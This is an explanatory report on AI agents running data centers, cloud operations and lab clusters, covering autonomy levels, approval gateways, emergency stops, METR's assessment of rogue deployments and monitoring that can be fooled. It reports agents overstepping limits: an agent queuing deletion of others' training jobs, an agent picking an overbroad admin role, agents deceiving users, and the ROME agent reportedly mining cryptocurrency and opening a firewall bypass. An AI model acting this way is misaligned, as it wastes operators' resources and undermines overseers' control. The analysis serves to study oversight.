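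Within two years, Google went from using AI to recommend cooling settings to letting AI control the cooling. Its AI company DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor readings, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict how different settings would affect energy use. The first version recommended settings, and the site's operators applied them. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, reported 40 percent less energy for cooling and a 15 percent cut in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. At a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.12, that cut would save 1.8 megawatts.

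The operators liked the savings but found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By 2018 the system was controlling the equipment directly, as Gamble and Gao explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors and looked for the settings that would use the least energy within safety limits. It discarded options whose effects it could not predict confidently. It then checked the chosen settings against limits the operators had written, and the local control system checked them again before applying them. Operators could return to the ordinary controls at any time.

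Savings rose from 12 percent to about 30 percent over the first months. Google had kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment could handle, and gave up some savings to do so.

People found it tedious to approve each decision, so they replaced per-decision sign-off with a standing approval, and the evidence suggests this was a sensible trade. But cooling suits automatic control unusually well, because operators can define "too hot" as a temperature, sensors detect it within minutes, and a bad setting is usually easy to reverse. Other decisions, such as whether to run another copy of a model, depend on what people want, which no sensor can measure.

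Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on a site's historical records so it did not have to experiment on live equipment. In a large production data center, the controller cut cooling energy by 14 to 21 percent while staying within the operators' limits. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, proposes that agents control computing, networks and energy together and test each action on a digital twin, a simulation of the site, before carrying it out. This is one engineer's design and does not describe current practice.

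In the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey of data-center operators, most said they would trust a properly trained AI system to analyze sensor data or predict maintenance needs, but few would let it change equipment settings. Google had let an AI system do this seven years earlier, but its own staff had built the system, while most operators would have to trust a supplier's.

### Power as a limit

Electricity limits a site more firmly than a quota does, because an administrator can raise a quota in a minute but a new substation takes years. According to Cruzes, AI data centers draw tens to hundreds of megawatts each, and air cooling alone becomes impractical above roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. A machine with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts, so two or three such machines bring a rack to that limit, and operators of denser racks use liquid cooling.

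At ten kilowatts per machine, a site with 100 megawatts for computing can run about 10,000 such machines. If each holds one copy of the 250-billion-parameter model, the site can't run more than about 10,000 copies, whatever its quotas allow. This limit applies to the total number of copies, regardless of whose they are.

Software also decides which jobs to slow or pause when power is short. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) reports a test on 256 GPUs in Phoenix, Arizona, in which software cut the cluster's power use by 25 percent for three hours during high demand on the grid. The software chose which jobs to slow or pause using labels that showed how much delay was acceptable for each. As with priorities, the software decided when to act on labels that people had chosen.

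Cruzes notes that some workloads are much easier to shift than others. Operators can postpone batch analysis or move it to another site. Training runs, the most power-hungry jobs, are among the hardest to move because their machines have to work in step and close together.

### Keeping the processors running

Hardware fails often when thousands of GPUs run together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, while Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Automation could handle the rest partly because the training run regularly saved its progress and could resume from the last copy.

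Companies now use AI for some of this work, but their descriptions don't always separate finding a fault from fixing it. NVIDIA (2026) describes agents that its engineers use on the company's own GPU clusters. Separate agents specialize in areas such as hardware, failed jobs and Kubernetes. They detect failures, trace causes across systems and post recommendations in a chat window. They can compare dashboards, which helps when a slow training run looks like a software problem on one and a network problem on another.

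An AI-generated summary accompanying NVIDIA's post emphasizes "read-only investigation to build trust" and engineers reviewing the evidence before acting. But in the description of a diagram in the same post, the agents run commands to resolve issues. An engineer or another agent can start them. NVIDIA restricts the agents to approved tools and lets engineers track every action, safeguards that make the most sense if the agents can sometimes make changes.

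Microsoft's October 2026 account of its fleet, *AI transformation across the infrastructure lifecycle* (Borkar, 2026), is more general. It describes the work as connecting insights across chips, systems, the supply chain and fleet operations.

Another Microsoft source, *Predicting and detecting failures* (Russinovich, 2026), describes a system that predicts hardware failures, moves eligible workloads to other machines and notifies customers when they need to act. The system relies on machine learning and measurements from across the fleet, according to Microsoft's *Azure Failure Prediction and Detection for Workload Reliability* (2026).

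A system that moves workloads off machines it predicts will crash can reasonably act on weak evidence. If a move interrupts a workload for five seconds and a crash would interrupt it for an hour, moving it reduces the expected interruption whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 720. Waiting for a person to confirm each prediction would probably cause more downtime than the false alarms do. The case for moving is weaker for GPU machines, which providers often can't move while they are running.

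Microsoft also has agents that repair its GPU fleet. QCon AI's *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for mid-December, describes agents that "now handle routine failures". The speaker, Microsoft engineer Diego Iruretagoyena, says that a year ago more clusters meant more people working through written repair procedures, but that human effort now stays nearly constant as the fleet grows. The agents can choose only from a fixed list of actions, must base their decisions on evidence, gain autonomy in stages and hand some cases to people.

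A fixed list of allowed actions is a fairly strong safeguard, because an agent that can only restart a machine or take it out of service can't raise a quota. But if the same team looks after ten times as many clusters, each cluster gets a tenth of the human attention it used to.

In networking, Microsoft claims that AI has cut the time needed to detect faults in its fiber-optic cables by 60 percent and improved repair times by 25 percent. The smaller gain in repair is unsurprising, since someone may have to travel to the broken cable. Microsoft wants agents to eventually detect, diagnose and resolve most network incidents without manual intervention. It has been more cautious with an agent for customers' software. That agent investigates faults, but GeekWire reports that it won't restart a resource or change a configuration.

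### Robots and the people on site

Agents can restart a server through the network, but they can't replace a burnt-out power supply. *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Meta is testing robots that might do some of this physical work, including swapping cables and restarting servers. Meta is trying machines from Watney Robotics, ABB and Kinova in Iowa and Ohio. According to Techstrong IT, the robots still depend on human supervision, and their speed and battery life limit them.

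TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* cites one worried worker's estimate that robots could replace up to 80 percent of the human workload. Meta hasn't confirmed the estimate or announced a timetable for wider use of the robots, according to tbreak.

Cables cause much of the difficulty because they bend, overlap and hide the parts behind them. Microsoft's *CRAFT*, a page on the company's robotics research, describes a tool modeled on chopsticks that slides between cables and clears a space around a port. One robot arm holds the cables aside while another inserts the connector. In a separate demonstration, a robot removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. Microsoft calls fully automated data centers a vision for the future.

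Robots are further along with simpler jobs. Robot dogs patrol some data centers, film them around the clock and raise alerts about security threats, according to Fortune (2026). *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (Sheera, 2026) notes that "tugger" robots can move heavy racks.

People still install most new equipment, replace failed parts in crowded racks, connect and repair liquid cooling, and maintain pumps, generators and high-voltage equipment. They also deal with whatever the robots drop or can't reach. Without staff, a data center would gradually lose capacity as its parts wore out, so the AI systems running there still depend on human labor.

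Because of this dependence, technicians have little control over individual workloads. A repair ticket usually names the rack, the machine and the faulty part, but not the program that was running there. In a cloud data center, technicians normally cannot log in to a customer's machine or tell whether it is running a payroll database or a copy of a language model. They can unplug a machine if they suspect something is wrong, but the scheduler would treat the shutdown as a hardware failure and try to restart the workload elsewhere.

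## AI agents that operate cloud systems

Engineers fix many faults in cloud services remotely by restarting a program, undoing a change or adding machines. When an alarm goes off, day or night, an on-call engineer has to find the cause and decide what to do. This work is called site reliability engineering (SRE), which began at Google. Companies now hand some of it to operations agents, AI systems that diagnose faults in live systems and propose or make changes.

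When an overloaded service is an AI model, an agent may start more copies of the model. Whether a person approves the new copies depends on how much the company lets the agent do on its own.

### Google's levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels that Google uses to decide this.

| Level | What software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Raises alerts | Investigates, chooses a fix and carries it out |
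| L1, assisted | Also investigates and suggests causes | Chooses a fix and carries it out |
| L2, partial autonomy | Also prepares a fix and carries it out once approved | Approves each fix beforehand |
| L3, high autonomy | Also approves its own fixes in well-defined situations | Handles unfamiliar incidents and often gets a notice of the rest |
| L4, full autonomy | Plans several steps, changes course if they fail and continues until the system is stable | Sets the limits in advance |

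At L2, a person approves each decision. At L3, someone has given agents standing approval to make a certain kind of fix. An agent can be at L3 for one kind of incident and L2 for another. To move up, it has to match fixes that human experts have verified, often enough and for long enough that luck is an unlikely explanation.

According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, L2 is both a fallback for when a safety check fails and a "short-lived" stage in which engineers learn to trust the checks. In the second case, Google intends from the start to remove human approval.

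The main reason is that Google wants to hold operations costs steady as AI speeds up software development. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that don't scale, and want engineers to design limits for agents instead. But Google's agent passes the incidents it can't solve to those same engineers. An engineer who goes from handling five incidents a week to one a month gets less practice, and that one is likely to be harder.

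### One incident from alert to fix

Google built the AI Operator agent to respond first to alerts. Suppose a service runs in five cells (separate groups of machines), and users of one cell start seeing errors at 03:00.

A read-only system called AI Alert first spends about two minutes gathering evidence, such as recent changes and similar past incidents. AI Operator then follows several lines of investigation at once, using examples of how engineers investigated comparable faults. It can start sub-agents to examine a log or a related program more closely. The on-call engineer can read AI Operator's reasoning on a central screen and redirect it at any step. In this case, it finds that the errors began when a new version of the service reached the cell. It proposes draining the cell, which means sending its users to the other four until someone repairs it.

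To drain the cell, AI Operator has to send a request to Actus, a separate gateway between Google's agents and the company's live systems. Actus gives agents a list of permitted tools and turns the request into an exact plan. It checks that the plan relates to an open incident and doesn't clash with another action in progress. It also does a dry run, which predicts what the plan would do without changing anything.

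The same fix can be safe at one hour and dangerous at another. If each of the five cells is using 60 percent of its capacity, draining one raises the other four to 75 percent. At a regional peak, with every cell at 85 percent, draining one would push the other four to 106 percent and spread the outage to everyone.

If the incident is minor and the checks pass, Actus carries out the plan without human approval. If it finds high risk or an unusual state in the live system, it downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer. At present, critical operations always need an engineer's approval.

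Actus then checks that the change went through, and AI Operator waits for a set time to see whether the alert clears. If the alert doesn't clear, AI Operator investigates again and proposes a different change. If it can't find the cause, or the problem is outside its limits, it calls an engineer and posts its whole investigation so the engineer doesn't have to start over.

Engineers also have an emergency stop, which Google calls the "Red Button". It lets them pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission everywhere, so that agents again need approval for each fix. Pausing doesn't undo what the agents have already done, and withdrawing L3 during a large outage could send a few busy engineers hundreds of approval requests at once.

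Keeping Actus separate from AI Operator is a good design because Google can replace the AI model without loosening the limits on what the model may change. But Actus mostly checks whether an action is safe, not whether it is the right one. It would probably let an agent drain a healthy cell on a quiet night. It might also let an agent use another permitted tool to add capacity to a service that is overloaded only because a faulty program keeps calling it. Tying each action to an open incident helps only if agents can't open incidents themselves.

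### What Google has measured

Google's published time savings come from tools that give engineers information and leave the fix to them. One tool, Incident Hypothesis, suggests a likely cause and ways to check it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it cut the average time to mitigation (the time until the harm to users stops) by 10 percent in A/B tests comparing incidents handled with and without the tool.

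Another tool, Investigation Dashboards, gathers the relevant evidence on one screen. It cut the time by about 44 percent for the incidents it supports, though the comparison behind that figure is less clear. For an incident that used to take an hour, a 10 percent cut would save 6 minutes and a 44 percent cut would save about 26.

AI Operator has worked on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report its success rate or estimate how much time it saves. They describe one incident it fixed and one in which it got the cause wrong and failed. In the second case, another AI model criticized its reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it.

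Research on other companies' agents has the same gap. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 sources on using language models to run networks and computer systems. It found fairly strong evidence that the models can retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence about agents that change configurations or act on their own.

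Bilal and colleagues also define autonomy differently from Google. They describe level *k* by three lists:

*A*ₖ = (tools that only read, tools that can change things, checks the agent cannot bypass).

Under this definition, Google's move from L2 to L3 removes a person from the third list. Bilal and colleagues argue that an agent with more power to change things needs stronger checks, so a company that removes the person should be able to name what it added instead, which in Google's case is mainly Actus.

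### Autonomous repair of Microsoft's network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), by an engineer at Microsoft's Azure networking group, is one of the few reports on agents that act without approval. It describes a system with four agents. An intake agent classifies the incident and decides whether the system can handle it. A planning agent picks a likely cause and writes a plan, including conditions for giving up. An execution agent carries out the plan, and a verification agent checks the result and reverses the change if the network doesn't recover.

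Malik also defines five levels. At the first, agents only advise. At the second, they act with prior approval; at the third, they act alone and a person reviews afterwards; at the fourth, they act alone in approved categories with nobody involved. At the fifth, they can revise their own procedures, a power that Google's description of L4 doesn't include.

Software can reverse a promotion automatically. If the agents fail too often at one type of incident, it moves them to a lower level for that type. If failures rise across incident types, the whole system can go back to only giving advice.

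According to Malik, the agents resolve more than 90 percent of well-understood failures without human help, and do it about a hundred times faster than engineers did, in minutes instead of hours. They act unnecessarily in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and none of those actions affected customers.

These are impressive results for routine faults. The 90 percent doesn't include unusual failures, which still go to engineers, and Malik gives no number of incidents. The number matters most for the claim of no harm to customers. If *n* incidents pass without harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as about

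3/*n*.

At this rate, a run of *n* harmless incidents would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. After 300 such incidents, the rate could be as high as 1 percent, and after 30,000, about 0.01 percent. At the 5 percent rate, 10,000 incidents on a large network could lead to almost 500 unneeded changes.

### What commercial agents may do by default

Customers of the big cloud providers can now buy similar agents. Many customers will keep the vendor's default settings, so those settings often determine whether anyone approves a change.

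| Product | Allowed without approval by default | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Ops Agent | Investigating and reading data | Every change, and the customer has to enable changes first |
| Azure SRE Agent | Changes made under an incident response plan or scheduled task | Changes to Azure resources in other work |
| Pulumi Neo | Investigating, including opening stored credentials | Previewing or making a change, and proposing code |

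Amazon's product, formerly called DevOps Agent, is the most restricted. On August 25, 2026, AWS announced "directed actions" in *What's new*. These are operations that the agent carries out at a user's request. Actions that create or modify anything are off by default. Once a customer enables them, the agent proposes the exact operation and the steps for undoing it, and "nothing runs until you approve", according to AWS.

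In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the feature three days after its release. The agent's standard role allows almost everything except managing accounts and identities, but for each approved action the agent gets temporary credentials that cover only that operation. Even after a person has approved the request, the agent won't delete resources, change the boundaries on its own permissions, or launch a machine that comes with its own permissions, since such a machine might do things the agent can't.

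The limits can prevent simple repairs. Takayama broke a demonstration service by removing a firewall rule. The agent identified the problem but couldn't restore the rule, because that operation wasn't on Amazon's list of supported actions. In a second test, the agent asked to add a missing network route, Takayama clicked "Approve", and the service recovered.

An agent that needs human approval still has some influence over limits. AWS says the agent may recommend fixes such as raising rate limits and adding database capacity. An engineer handling an outage has a strong reason to accept such a suggestion and little reason to lower the limit once the outage is over.

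Microsoft has moved in the other direction. It once wrote that, by default, Azure SRE Agent "never executes write actions on Azure resources without explicit human approval." According to an earlier version of Microsoft's *Run modes* documentation, incident response plans started in Review mode, where a person approves each change. A global setting, also Review by default, prevented any plan from running with more autonomy.

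According to the current version of Microsoft's *Run Modes*, incident response plans start in Autonomous mode, and the global setting applies only if a plan has no mode of its own. New agents still have Review as their global setting, so a customer could see "Review" on the settings page, create a response plan without changing its mode, and end up with an agent that changes live systems without asking. This default contradicts Microsoft's recommendation to use Review for production incidents.

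Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data without approval, unless the customer adds separate rules. In Autonomous mode, it can run any operation available through Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow, including creating resources, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. If it lacks a permission, it asks a user for temporary access, according to Microsoft's *Run modes*.

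Microsoft suggests that customers watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and switch to Autonomous mode for the kinds they always approve. This is reasonable if the person approving them has been checking them, but the record would look the same if that person had been clicking "Approve" without reading. Malik uses the rate at which people override the agents as one criterion for promotion, which has the same weakness, although that system also counts failures and reversed changes.

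Microsoft reports using more than 1,300 of the product's agents across its own services, with 35,000 incidents mitigated and 20,000 engineering hours saved a month. These figures don't separate the fixes that a person approved from those made without approval. For its wider range of Azure agents, Microsoft describes a future in which agents act within company policy "with humans always in the loop". An agent in Autonomous mode fits that description only if writing the policy counts as being in the loop.

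Pulumi, which sells infrastructure-as-code software, has an agent called Neo with three modes. In Review mode, which Pulumi says is the default, Neo needs approval to preview a change, make it or propose new code. In Balanced mode it needs approval only to make the change, and in Auto mode it needs none. In every mode, Neo can investigate without approval. Pulumi's *Neo's permissions model* explains this as a way to avoid consent fatigue, and advises customers who need a firm boundary to set it with permissions.

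By default, Pulumi's Neo agent runs scheduled tasks without approvals and with "read-only" permissions, but the read-only limit applies only to Pulumi's own service. Neo can still open stored credentials for the customer's accounts at AWS or another provider. Pulumi warns that Neo is instructed not to change anything in those accounts, but that no technical barrier prevents it.

In November 2026, Pulumi added agents that customers can design for particular jobs, such as routine maintenance. The agents prepare findings and code changes for a team to review, according to Pulumi (2026). Pulumi's *Work with tasks* explains that customers can also require a person to approve an agent's plan before it proceeds. The agent's usual approval mode then applies, so in Auto mode the plan is the only thing a person approves.

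### What benchmarks miss

Researchers compare operations agents on benchmarks such as ITBench, AIOpsLab and SREGym. In a typical test, software sets up a demonstration service and introduces a fault. The agent then has to find the fault or restore the service, and its score is the share of tasks it completes.

Such a score is useful for choosing between agents but of little use for deciding whether to let one act alone. Running out of time on a task and deleting the customer database during it each count as one failure, but in live use the first takes a few minutes of an engineer's time and the second could cost millions.

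Suppose an agent saves *s* dollars on an ordinary incident, and with probability *p* it makes a disastrous error that costs *C* dollars. Using it without approval pays only if

*p* < *s*/*C*

approximately. If it saves $500 per incident and a disaster costs $2 million, *p* has to be below 1 in 4,000. An agent that causes a disaster once in 2,000 incidents succeeds 99.95 percent of the time and still loses $500 per incident on average. A benchmark with 200 tasks would probably not reveal this, because there is a 90 percent chance that the agent would get through all 200 without a disaster. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need about 12,000 incidents without one to be reasonably sure that the agent was safe enough.

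Benchmarks also tend to give one agent a system to itself, while a real company may have several agents and engineers changing the same machines. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent trying to remove a machine permanently while another tries to replace it. If the removal happens first, the second agent finds the machine gone and builds a new one, but if the replacement happens first, the agent removing the machine may keep trying until it has destroyed the new one. The result depends on timing, even though each agent did its task correctly. Having a person approve each request may not help, because two engineers could each approve a sensible request without knowing about the other request. The paper proposes a layer of software that checks requests against each other before they reach the cloud provider.

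Every night, Google runs its agent on a changing set of recent real incidents and compares the results with what engineers did. A fix counts as correct only if every detail matches, including the exact program and version to roll back. This test is more realistic than one on a demonstration service, but it mostly shows whether the agent would have chosen the engineers' fix, not how much damage a wrong choice would have done.

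The answers used for grading could also be wrong. When an incident ends, software suggests a description of the fix, and the on-call engineer accepts, edits or rejects it. Google treats the result as expert-verified data. But a tired engineer may accept a description that is only nearly right, and whether the agent is judged ready for L3 then depends partly on that description.

Companies can make the problem easier by limiting the damage from each action. Suppose a gateway let the agent change only 1 percent of a service's machines at a time, so a disaster cost $20,000 instead of $2 million. The agent would then be worth using with an error rate of up to 1 in 40, and about 120 incidents without a disaster would be enough to show that it met this standard.

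## AI agents that run experiments on laboratory clusters

An operations agent starts machines when a service is overloaded or broken. At companies that develop AI, agents also start machines to run experiments, which usually means training a small model with one detail changed or running an existing model on a set of test questions. These agents already work inside the company, with much more direct access to its GPUs and models than a thief with a stolen cloud key would have.

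### How a laboratory divides its computers

AI laboratories ration their GPUs because none has enough for everything its researchers want to try. Companies publish few details, but rationing typically works at four levels. The figures below are for an imaginary laboratory with 100,000 GPUs.

| Level | Who decides | How often | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company plan | Executives | A few times a year | 20,000 GPUs for research, the rest for customers and large training runs |
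| Team allocation | Research managers | Every month or so | 2,000 GPUs for a team of 25 |
| Priority tier | The researcher, within limits set by managers | For each job | Guaranteed GPUs, or low priority on idle ones |
| Individual job | The scheduler | All day | Eight GPUs for four hours |

People argue about the first two levels because giving a GPU to one team leaves fewer for the others. They settle this before a researcher submits a job. The scheduler then checks whether the team has room and, if it does, starts the job.

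If the team's jobs average eight GPUs and four hours, its 2,000 GPUs can run 1,500 jobs a day. Reviewing each job for five minutes would take 125 hours a day, the full-time work of about 16 people. A team of 25 can't spare that many, whether or not it uses AI agents.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find the best of 30 training settings and then goes home. The agent writes the code, submits 30 jobs with the researcher's permissions, reads the results and submits 30 more with settings close to the best one. The 60 jobs use 1,920 GPU-hours, which is 4 percent of what the team can use in a day and worth about $7,900 at the rental price of eight-A100 machines. The agent chose these experiments to answer a question the researcher had approved, but the scheduler would also have started a 61st job unrelated to that question.

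The low-priority tier loosens the limits further by letting a team use idle GPUs beyond its own allocation until their owners need them. Because these jobs take nothing away from other teams, people have little reason to ask what a job is for.

Software also moves GPUs around within a single job. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, describes training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and software rewards its successes. The researchers' software first gives all the GPUs to the attempts. When enough have finished, it moves some GPUs to updating the model, then moves them back. It can also run tens of thousands of simultaneous sandboxes, which are isolated environments where the model can run code. Someone approving this job would be approving a number of GPUs, with little idea of what each one would be doing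 at any moment.

### What the companies say about agents and experiments

OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and are running more experiments, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). In the September post, OpenAI says it has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

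According to OpenAI, people still choose what the company studies and which findings it follows up, and they decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. These decisions mostly belong to the top two levels of the table. OpenAI's list of human decisions doesn't include starting an individual experiment.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up, uses the number of experiments and the number of lines of code changed as measures of research output. Such counts could mislead managers, because a researcher whose agents run a hundred pointless experiments a day would look productive. In September, OpenAI had warned that overall progress would probably be slower than these measures suggest.

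OpenAI's agents are better at monitoring experiments than at some of the programming behind them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs and completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day, which is enough to rent 29 eight-A100 machines for 24 hours and nearly twice the daily cost of Amazon's failed coding project.

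Anthropic's staff use its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode" by default, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's commands instead of a person. Research agents at one customer, Nuro, work overnight to improve test scores and have finished code ready for review by morning. Nuro's staff can reject the code, but only after the experiments have run.

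In a fall assessment, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

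The best evidence for Google and Meta is an earlier METR study of all four companies, which found agents doing significant engineering work. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that an agent working for an employee can usually use that employee's normal tools, including those that start cloud jobs. Google has stricter rules for agents that repair its live systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI guard their models' weights more closely than their GPUs. At both companies, two people must sign off before anyone gets access to the weights, according to 80,000 Hours. Per-decision sign-off is practical here because such requests are presumably much rarer than requests to run a job.

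### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents could misuse this access to start a rogue deployment, a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before they act. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

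METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

Agents could get computing power mostly through ordinary permissions. 80,000 Hours reports that an agent could obtain roughly as much as the employee it was working for. In the imaginary laboratory, that might be part of a team's 2,000 GPUs, enough to run several copies of a large model.

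The most likely motive is also fairly ordinary, since agents often have to finish a task within a limited computing budget and their training rewards them for appearing to succeed. In one case, a user told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to use a particular OpenAI model through an account that turned out to have no credit. Claude searched the internet for a free AI model and used that instead. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain lasting power.

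METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. METR took 18 cases from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

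On safeguards, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

METR doubted that a rogue deployment could last because the agents were weak at strategic judgment and stealth. They could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but did much worse when it wasn't. In one test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to earn as much money as it could. It earned nothing in any of four attempts, so a rogue copy of that model would have had trouble paying for its own machines.

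METR acknowledges weaknesses in its process. Companies could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information, so readers can't tell whether another company began the assessment and dropped out. The four that stayed could redact or anonymize private information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it depends on good relations with the companies.

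However, no company had the right to approve the published report. These pressures would tend to make METR's conclusions more reassuring, so they cast little doubt on its finding that agents could plausibly start small deployments. They are a better reason for caution about the claim that such deployments would be easy to shut down.

That claim also describes models from early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. In July, agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to one of the company's clusters and started workloads there. METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, but it does not appear to have published a second report by early December. Its fall assessment covered only Anthropic and dealt with the speed of research.

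### The training jobs an agent nearly deleted

An agent that can start jobs on a cluster can often stop other people's jobs too. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill programs in about 2,000 pods, the groups of programs that Kubernetes manages as units. Claude had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic doesn't explain what Claude was trying to achieve.

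The damage would have depended on what the commands deleted. Suppose the jobs were using 300 GPUs and saved their progress every hour. Stopping them would lose an average of half an hour of work, or 150 GPU-hours, worth about $600. If the commands also erased the saved progress of jobs that had been running for ten days, the loss would be 72,000 GPU-hours, worth about $295,000.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) checks each proposed action for signs that it is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude can look for a safer approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval.

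In another internal case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and the check caught the mismatch. This mistake could have been worse than the deletions, because an administrator can issue new credentials.

Anthropic chose these examples to promote auto mode, and in its own tests the check missed some dangerous commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

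The check is also better suited to catching destructive mistakes than wasteful ones. The classifier screens for actions that are destructive and hard to undo, such as deleting someone else's training job. An unnecessary experiment destroys nothing, stays inside the company's systems and can be stopped at any time. The classifier might flag an experiment that clearly had nothing to do with the user's request, but it would probably allow an agent to run 600 relevant experiments when 60 would have been enough.

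### The ROME agent and the mining claim

*Let It Flow*, a paper by the Alibaba-affiliated researchers who trained ROME, reports that an agent used their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had alerted the team early one morning to a burst of security violations from its training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like mining.

The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations returned at irregular intervals over several runs. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the logs, they found that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. In one case, it had connected an Alibaba machine to an outside computer in a way that could let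 someone bypass the firewall's limits on incoming traffic.

The researchers write that none of the agent's tasks called for mining or for such a connection. They call the behavior an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning. This might mean that the agent was trying to get money or computing power for its task, or only that training happened to produce a strange habit. They don't show how mining would have helped the agent finish a task or earn a reward.

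There are other reasons for doubt. The account takes up a few paragraphs of a long paper about something else. It omits the logs, the number of GPUs involved, how long they were used, and what became of any coins. Skeptics have suggested that an employee was mining, or that an outsider had planted instructions for the agent. The researchers and Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters' questions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

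It isn't clear which model was responsible. The researchers write that the behavior arose during reinforcement learning, which suggests ROME. But they discuss it in the part of the paper about preparing training data, and some of that data came from stronger models, including Claude and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen, working through tasks in sandboxes.

Comparing the alerts with the logs provides decent evidence that an agent's actions caused the traffic. Without the logs, there is much less reason to be confident about why the agent acted, or that nobody had told it to do the mining.

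If the account is right, the agent diverted GPUs that the company had already assigned to training, so it didn't need a larger quota or a new job. An administrator who looked only at the team's allocation would have seen nothing unusual. The firewall detected the network traffic, but the paper doesn't mention any alarm about what the GPUs were computing.

Afterwards, the researchers built training examples in which an agent encounters security traps and acts safely. They also tightened the restrictions on the model, Axios reports. Their sandbox software was already supposed to limit each sandbox's network access, and they don't explain why those limits failed.

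### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model (a model at the leading edge of what AI can do) for research that makes later models more capable. The Straits Times reports that the wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps toward the laws he wants. He recommends that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic's own wait is an experiment, and he says it may get longer.

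The rule works differently from a pause in research, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If a company finishes a new model every *g* days and waits *w* days before using it, its researchers must do without the newest model for a fraction

*w*/*g*

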